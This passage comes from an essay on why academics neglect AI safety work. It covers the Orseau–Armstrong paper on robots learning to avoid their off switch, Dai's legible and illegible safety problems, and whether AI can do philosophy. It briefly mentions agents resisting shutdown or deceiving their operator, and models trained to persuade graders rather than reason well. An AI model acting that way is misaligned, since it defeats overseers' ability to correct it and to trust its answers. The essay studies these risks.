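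AI has changed that competition. *Mathematicians are feeling the doom* describes academics panicking because amateurs can get a theorem that would once have made a career by asking an AI model. If a problem is well enough defined to attract a mathematician, an AI model may solve it before she does. Kosoy's critical mass of results could then accumulate quickly, but nobody would get much credit for it. Deciding which problems to state would still take judgement, which few departments reward on its own.

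### Forty experts and 133 papers

Academics may already find the questions interesting and important enough, but they may stay away because there is no agreed test of good work and only a few experts can tell it from bad. If there are 40 such experts, each will write ten reviews a year, and every paper needs three reviews, the field can judge only 133 papers a year, however many people want to write them. An academic could become another expert, but she might need a year or two of study that produces no papers.

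A commenter on *The role of academia in AI safety* suggests that people outside universities should create "the ImageNet Challenge of AI Alignment" and leave academics to win it. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and from 2010 researchers competed to write the program that identified the objects in them most accurately. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won with an error rate of about 15 percent, compared with 26 percent for the next best entry, and people could see that it had won without understanding neural networks.

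Another commenter doubted that academics are especially good at solving well-defined problems. He argued that mechanistic interpretability had been well defined for at least two years, but most of the progress had come from companies. Someone replied that universities had produced LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for explaining a model's predictions. Both may be right, because LIME and SHAP estimate which parts of an input affected the answer, while mechanistic interpretability is the search for the computation inside the model that produced the answer.

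A contest for alignment would also be harder to score than ImageNet, where people could label the photographs correctly. To score a method for controlling machines that can outwit people, the judges would have to know when a machine had outwitted them.

Mathematics offers a standard that avoids this difficulty. *Math for AI safety* points readers to an atlas maintained by Mario Brčić, which collects results relevant to AI safety with proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The atlas also includes verdicts on submitted solutions to the open problems. A referee doesn't have to trust the author of a Lean proof, or even be able to follow it. But Lean checks only that a conclusion follows from the definitions, so someone still has to judge how well a definition of "safe" matches actual safety.

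### The paper on the red button

Armstrong had said that academics would take up a question once somebody restated it in their own terms. In 2016 he tried this with Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) is about how to stop a machine that learns by trial and error from learning to avoid its off switch.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human switches the robot off and brings it in. Going outside therefore earns at most 0.5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners wanted it outside. A robot that could disable the switch might learn to do that instead.

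Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. After each action, it updates its estimate of how much that action is worth. One standard method, Q-learning, uses

*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

which is the reward *r* it has just received plus the value of the best action it could take next, discounted by a factor γ. Another method, Sarsa, uses *r* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action it really does take next. If a human forces the next action on the robot, Sarsa counts that as part of the task, but Q-learning doesn't. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is already "safely interruptible", meaning that in the long run it learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Sarsa becomes so if it uses the action the robot would have chosen by itself.

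The theorems require a robot to ignore some interruptions at first and fewer later, because a robot that humans always interrupt in some situation may never find out what would have happened there. The most general learner in the paper obeys an interruption at step *t* with probability 1 − 1/log(*t* + 1). If these are natural logarithms, it would still ignore about 7 percent of interruptions after a million steps.

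Yudkowsky said Armstrong had to dumb this paper down, and he counts obscuring it with fancy equations as dumbing down. He thought it was far below Armstrong's earlier work on corrigibility, the design of machines that let people correct them or shut them down. He also complained that Armstrong had to remove all the caveats and any admission that the work was incomplete.

The last complaint is wrong as stated. Orseau and Armstrong mention the fear that a superintelligent machine would resist being shut down, and they cite the earlier work on corrigibility. They also admit in their conclusion that some kinds of learning may not be easy to make interruptible, and that interruptions the machine knows about in advance may need a completely different solution. But Yudkowsky could reply that these are the wrong caveats. In the introduction, they present one of their theorems as a counter-example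 to the fear about superintelligence, though it describes an idealised learner after unlimited experience and interruptions that always work as designed, so a hurried reader could conclude that someone had solved the original problem.

Yudkowsky had earlier been kinder to the paper, calling it groundbreaking in *Interruptibility*, a wiki entry he last edited in February 2017. The two opinions are compatible because the entry treats interruptibility as one part of corrigibility, seen from a machine learning standpoint.

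Armstrong was harder on the mathematics than Yudkowsky was, calling it fun but ultimately pointless. He still defended the paper because writing it had taught him to express his ideas in models that machine-learning researchers like, and he could now design similar methods for practically any agent. He also planned for the paper to present part of the problem and part of a solution, so that once researchers accepted both, he could describe a harder version as the known problem with one extra assumption.

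Other researchers did extend the definition. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) applies it to several machines that learn together, each of which a human can interrupt separately. Safe interruptibility also became one of the test problems in a set of small simulated worlds that DeepMind released the same year. So part of the plan worked within about a year, but academics made the problem harder in a way that suited their tools, by adding more machines rather than by assuming a machine clever enough to deceive the person at the button.

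Bensinger accepted Armstrong's reasoning but worried about the effect if many people did the same. If the best-known papers on alignment hide why they matter, hundreds of researchers may learn the wrong lesson before anyone states the real problem. MIRI had faced the same choice, and had tried publishing a short paper without the full motivation alongside a longer version that explained it. This takes the author little extra work, and a referee who dislikes speculation never has to see the longer version.

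### A Fields medallist changes topic

Academics can't take up even a well-translated problem if they lack the funding or job security to work on it. Myers found that biomedical scientists would need millions of dollars in expected funding to make even a moderate change of direction, and many academics take up new topics only after tenure. *Math for AI safety* lists several ways to make a move easier, including a month-long course on the theory, a conference called ILIAD, and institutes that take fellows and visitors. These would help a mathematician to start, but if she is on the tenure track, she also needs her department to count the papers.

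Funders could pay for permanent posts, but a commenter on *The role of academia in AI safety* doubts that this would change much. He suspects that a university would accept money for a professorship in AI safety, then let its professors continue their existing work and add "AI safety" to their CVs. He would rather fund a specific project by a specific professor. Project funding is easier to check, but it supports only work that someone can already describe in a proposal.

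The career of the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is a test of how security and prestige affect what an academic works on. In *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he told Quanta Magazine that beauty matters when you look at mathematics from a distance, but "when you're zoomed in, you just want to win". About two years before the 2026 Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, he realised that he might get it. He gave up the "cool little things" he enjoyed and worked on projects he thought the judges would value. After winning, he announced that he would leave the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI, according to Rieger's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (2026).

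So the hope of a prize influenced even a professor whose reputation was already secure, and he made his biggest change of topic after winning it. But in 2025, while he was still competing for the prize, he had already co-written a paper on how AI might kill most or all of humanity.

Tsimerman also doesn't give conceptual merit as his reason. Rieger reports that he considers AI safety the most important question of our time, and Quanta Magazine reports that he expects AI to surpass mathematicians at mathematics within two years. He moved because of the stakes, and because his old field would soon offer him fewer chances to succeed. As a Fields medallist, he could have made the subject respectable in mathematics departments, as Chalmers did among philosophers, but he decided that a company was a better place to work on it.

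### Problems that decision-makers can't see

Dai had often asked for more philosophers to work on alignment, but in 2025 he felt bad, without knowing why, when he heard that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to do so. He concluded that he really wanted philosophers to work on problems that hardly anyone could see.

Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and government policymakers can readily see and understand it, so they are unlikely to release an AI system, or allow its release, until the problem seems solved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may release the system or allow its release while the problem remains unsolved. Problems lie on a scale between the two.

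Dai concludes from this that good work on a real, legible problem may leave the world worse off. Suppose a company won't release a powerful system until it has solved a legible problem, which will take eight years. Meanwhile, a few researchers have a 10 percent chance each year of solving an illegible problem that the company knows nothing about. They have a 57 percent chance of solving it before the release. If extra researchers join the company and help solve the legible problem in five years, that chance falls to 41 percent. If the extra researchers had instead explained the illegible problem clearly enough for the company to wait, they would have done almost as much good as by solving it.

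Several readers replied that companies don't wait. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and called itself MechaHitler. About a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. If the company in the example would release its system after five years regardless, solving the legible problem by then would make the system safer. This reply weakens Dai's argument but doesn't refute it, because he needs only that solving a known problem makes some releases come sooner. It weakens his remedy at least as much, because a company that ignores the problems it can see is unlikely to delay a release over one that philosophers have just explained to it.

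Dai himself raised an objection that he attributed to Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on people's judgements of their answers. Researchers may need to solve legible problems before they can solve less legible ones. For example, they might need to learn how to align today's models before aligning models too capable for people to check. Dai answered that there may be even more obscure problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. Neither point settles the matter in general, because the answer depends on whether solving the first problem leads to solving the second.

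Another reader thought Dai hadn't gone far enough, because progress on a legible problem can make an illegible one worse. His example was the same training method, which rewards a model for answers that people approve of and so may also reward mistakes that people don't notice.

Illegible problems may be illegible because they don't matter much, and this is the objection most relevant to academic neglect. One reader suggested asking, for each problem on Dai's list, how it could lead to a catastrophe if nobody solved it. The longer people have tried and failed to find a convincing story, the more likely it is that there isn't one. He proposed recording how many hours each person had spent trying. This would be an easy way to distinguish neglect from sensible avoidance, though it would work poorly if the people looking for a story shared a blind spot.

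Dai expects problems that leaders can't see to be obscure to researchers and funders too, and therefore neglected. This is often true, but some problems are clear to researchers and not to leaders, or the reverse. A specialist can follow a proof about safely interruptible machines that means little to a minister. The fear that AI will take over the world is easy for a minister to understand, but academics avoided the subject for decades because they didn't know how to study it. Meeting Kosoy's condition would make a problem visible to mathematicians, but somebody would still have to explain it to everyone else.

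### Can an AI do philosophy?

Dai's main example of an illegible problem is AI philosophical competence, meaning how well an AI system reasons about questions that have no agreed method, such as what is good. In June 2026, Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle advanced AI, interviewed him about it and asked, among other things, whether the wisdom of the best AI systems must lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science. If it does, people may trust an AI system's advice about the far future because its answers in physics were right. Dai also hopes that AI advisers will eventually explain other illegible problems to decision-makers, which they can do only if they are good at philosophy.

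The question of what philosophers are doing when they reason well, and whether a machine could learn to do it, is interesting by any ordinary standard, but few academics work on it. It falls short on most of the proposed conditions.

The study of philosophical reasoning has little mathematics that would satisfy Kosoy, perhaps because of what counts as philosophy. *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing* defines philosophy roughly as whatever is left once people have moved every problem with a known formal method into a field of its own. Logic and physics both used to belong to philosophy. If someone found a good mathematical theory of one part of philosophical reasoning, that part would presumably become a separate field too, and the theory would explain little of what remained.

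Judging the work is even harder. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog writes that the biggest part of the challenge is that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable, though he still thinks it reasonably likely that AI can do good philosophy. A researcher could ask philosophers to mark an AI's essays, but a model trained to earn high marks might learn to persuade the markers instead of reasoning better. Dai warns that it is much easier to make an AI look more competent at philosophy than to make it more competent.

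Dai calls the study of how philosophy works "metaphilosophy", a term even sympathetic readers find hard to use. One, in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, called the concept "so hopelessly broad" that thinking hard enough about any problem leads to it. Another disliked the word itself, arguing that great philosophers from Plato to Kant had already done metaphilosophy and that people who use the term have a reputation as bores. He admitted he hadn't tried very hard to replace it, but suggested several alternatives, including "insight-seeking".

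A narrower version might suit philosophers better. They have long discussed how a novice can tell which of two disagreeing experts to trust. If one of the experts were an AI, a philosophy journal could already send the question to referees. But this version would leave out how to build an AI that deserves the trust, just as the paper on interruptions left out the machine that tricks its operator. When a reader told Dai's supporters that metaphilosophy needed a dramatically narrower scope, one replied that narrowing it too early returns you to the way of thinking you were trying to escape.

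The practical conditions look better, since philosophers now have a journal where they can discuss AI safety, and Forethought takes visiting scholars. But six years after Dai listed problems in alignment that philosophers could work on, he was still asking why so few of them did.

Academics may also have a reason unrelated to their careers to leave the question alone. Doing philosophy well requires general abilities, such as reasoning precisely and noticing when you are confused. Teaching these to an AI might make it more capable at everything else, including whatever made it dangerous. Dai accepts that this is a major risk. He would prefer to pause AI development and regards improving an AI's philosophy as part of a second-best plan.

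### Should outsiders seek academic acceptance?

Krueger thinks people outside universities make their work needlessly hard for academics to use. In *Publish or perish*, he recalls telling several of them to write up their results properly and submit them to machine-learning conferences. They answered that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. When he pointed out that strangers might have useful expertise, they said they didn't know how to write such papers, and then that nobody had the time or wanted to. Krueger concluded that the problem was incentives, and that funders should make their money conditional on work that others can follow.

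Krueger also suggested, more cynically, that not publishing protects a researcher's position. Anyone who wants to join in has to talk to her, and nobody more skilled will turn up to show that she is wrong. A reader objected that forum posts are free and often easier to read than papers, so if either keeps outsiders away, it is the journals. Others thought that people simply found academic writing boring. Krueger replied that he was only describing what researchers gained, not accusing anyone of bad motives.

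Some readers of *Publish or perish* had seen the disadvantages of working outside academia. One had shown forum articles to people who worked in machine learning, who assumed that an author they had never heard of was unknown for a reason. Some couldn't tell whether an article was wrong, because it had too little mathematics or code to check. Another reader quoted Hanson, no admirer of academia, who thinks that amateurs often lose an early lead over academics because they focus less and rely on "easier, more direct methods". Amateurs discuss things informally and trust a small circle of enthusiasts, so their work appeals to fewer people.

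The best argument against Krueger came from a researcher who applies neuroscience to AI alignment and had published no peer-reviewed papers on it in two years of full-time work. He thought that for some people and projects, getting results into a machine-learning conference would halve the time left for research or, worse, change what they chose to study. He also thought that academics who already cared about AI risk would pass on the good ideas anyway. Because he talked to neuroscientists directly, he was confident that more of them knew his ideas than if he had used that time to write papers. A reader who favoured publishing replied that he was unusually energetic, and that most people would be better off with a peer-reviewed paper, especially if they had no doctorate.

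They also disagreed about whether the incentives lead researchers to publish too little or too much. One view was that researchers will publish too little, because the author does the work and everyone else benefits. The other was that they will publish too much, because publications bring jobs, grants and standing. Both can be true of different people. An assistant professor has strong reason to publish, while an independent researcher whose donors read forum posts has very little.

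Commenters on *The role of academia in AI safety* worried that if academia accepted the field, researchers who need papers would choose parts of the problem that they could study quickly with today's AI systems. If those parts were oversimplified, success with them might persuade people that alignment is easy. One commenter suspected that anyone who could simplify the problem without losing what matters would already have done the hardest part. Another thought academia might solve alignment in 100 years, but that the world needed a solution in ten.

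The essay's author replied that people have always solved complicated problems by breaking them into parts, and that breakthroughs come from understanding a problem in detail, not from discussing it vaguely. He also thought that academia and industry can make progress with many mediocre researchers, while the community outside them depends on a few exceptional ones. He expected a lot of crankery if that community tried to grow.

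These arguments are partly about different people. A professor who moves from computer vision to an easy problem in AI safety takes nothing away from the hard one, unless she would otherwise have worked on it. If 100 academics arrive to study the easy problem, the ten people already studying the hard one may carry on as before. The hard problem suffers if five of them switch because the easy one now offers jobs, or if funders can't tell the two apart. Finding out whether acceptance displaces the original questions would mean tracking the people who were already working on them, because a count of AI safety papers wouldn't show whether they had switched.
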